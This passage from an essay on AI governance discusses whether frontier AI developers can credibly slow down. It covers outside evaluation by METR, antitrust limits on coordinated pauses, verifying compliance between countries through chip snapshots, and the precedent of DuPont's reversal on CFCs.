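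METR has so far behaved better than this comparison suggests. It said publicly that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and Andersen did nothing like that to Enron. But Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement, and a different evaluator might be more careful not to offend the company. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter demanding full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation.

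Checking a slowdown should be easier than judging whether a model is safe. To confirm that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to make later ones more capable, METR would need to see when training finished and what researchers then used the model for. It would need only the computer logs to confirm that the next pretraining run starts in January. METR could report both without revealing any architectural secrets, and Anthropic could ask it right away to publish those facts. Outsiders currently have to take both promises on trust, and publishing the facts would make the promises much better evidence of what the company wants.

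Other steps are nearly as easy. OpenAI has published its perplexity scores, even though Pachocki accepts that competitors can learn from them where it stands. A developer could announce the dates of its large training runs in advance, or sign a pause agreement that takes effect only when the others sign. The risk is that a company takes many steps like these and points to how many it has taken, but never takes one that requires a substantial sacrifice.

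### Competition law

Rival companies that agree to slow down are agreeing to restrict what they sell, which competition law usually forbids. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court heard the case of a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Alaga and Schuett thought avoiding antitrust violations would be one of the main obstacles to their scheme.

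European law is at least as strict. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be trying to protect the public, unlike the carmakers, but the case shows that an agreement to hold back a technology can be illegal even if it doesn't fix prices.

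Competition law still allows a developer to slow down alone or publish its own conditions for a pause. American companies may also lobby together for a law that would restrict them all. They can send a draft agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, and Congress could pass the exemption that Amodei has suggested. A developer that blames antitrust law for its failure to coordinate should be able to say which of these options it has tried.

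### Checking another country

For an agreement between countries, checking compliance is a bigger problem than competition law. In "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips in large data centres should save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the owner's account of the training run. Governments would also have to track who bought the chips, so that nobody could train a model on a hidden stock.

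Inspectors might detect a forbidden training run this way, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a country was improving its models more slowly. Inspectors who only counted chips would have missed the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, because it did not come from faster growth in computing power. The pacing Amodei wants is therefore harder to verify than the pause he rejects. His waiting period would also be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to know what researchers were using each model for.

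Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Trump has dismissed calls to do so as "negative forces", CNA reports, and his administration relies mainly on voluntary pledges. It has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote. A hotline might help contain an accident and would give officials some practice talking to each other, but it doesn't restrict AI research.

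Beijing has called for international cooperation on AI for years and signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, but neither amounts to an offer to slow down. Amodei's proposal gives it little reason to make one, because he would also restrict China's access to chips and foreign data centres. To a Chinese official, this must look like an invitation to stop while behind. To win Beijing's agreement, an offer would probably have to relax some of those restrictions in return for inspections, and Amodei has not proposed such an exchange.

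### Should companies set the pace at all?

Karpf thinks all this gives the companies too large a role. He believes Amodei means what he says, but points out that every proposal in the September plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise any that got in its way. He thinks bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

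This is a strong objection to a pledge that the company interprets and an evaluator it can dismiss. It applies less to Amodei's November principles, which would let regulators block a training run whether or not Anthropic agreed. Karpf could answer that Anthropic would still be shaping the rules. One way to settle the argument is to see whether Anthropic supports a strict bill it did not write.

Even if Karpf is right that companies shouldn't decide how fast the whole field moves, each company still decides its own pace until a government sets it, so developers can't use his argument as an excuse for waiting.

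### DuPont and the ozone layer

At least one large manufacturer has supported international limits on its own product while still making it. In the 1970s, the chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. It then spent about a decade opposing regulation, partly through an industry group.

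DuPont changed its position and came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in September 1986, the year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978 while European producers kept much of that market, so DuPont had good reason to want a rule that applied to everyone. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

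DuPont was not being inconsistent when it kept making CFCs. But in early 1988, three senators reminded the company of its old promise, and on 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused to stop because he thought the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March, a panel of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere too. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether. It went on making them until the mid-1990s, when the strengthened treaty ended nearly all production in rich countries.

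Historians disagree about DuPont's motives. In "There's Money in the Air" (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that the company expected to profit from substitutes, which were more expensive and would sell only if the law restricted CFCs. The scientific evidence also mattered, given how quickly DuPont reversed itself in March 1988. By then it also knew that the treaty would restrain its competitors.

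DuPont's promise of the 1970s is much like Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In both cases the company judges the evidence, and DuPont still found it insufficient less than three weeks before it gave in. A verdict from scientists who didn't work for DuPont changed its mind. The International AI Safety Report, the work of about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, offers a similar outside assessment of AI, but no frontier developer has promised to stop if the report reaches a particular conclusion.

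Stopping was also easier for DuPont than it would be for Anthropic. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and it could sell its customers another refrigerant. Anthropic has no comparable substitute for new frontier models, although it could keep selling its existing ones.
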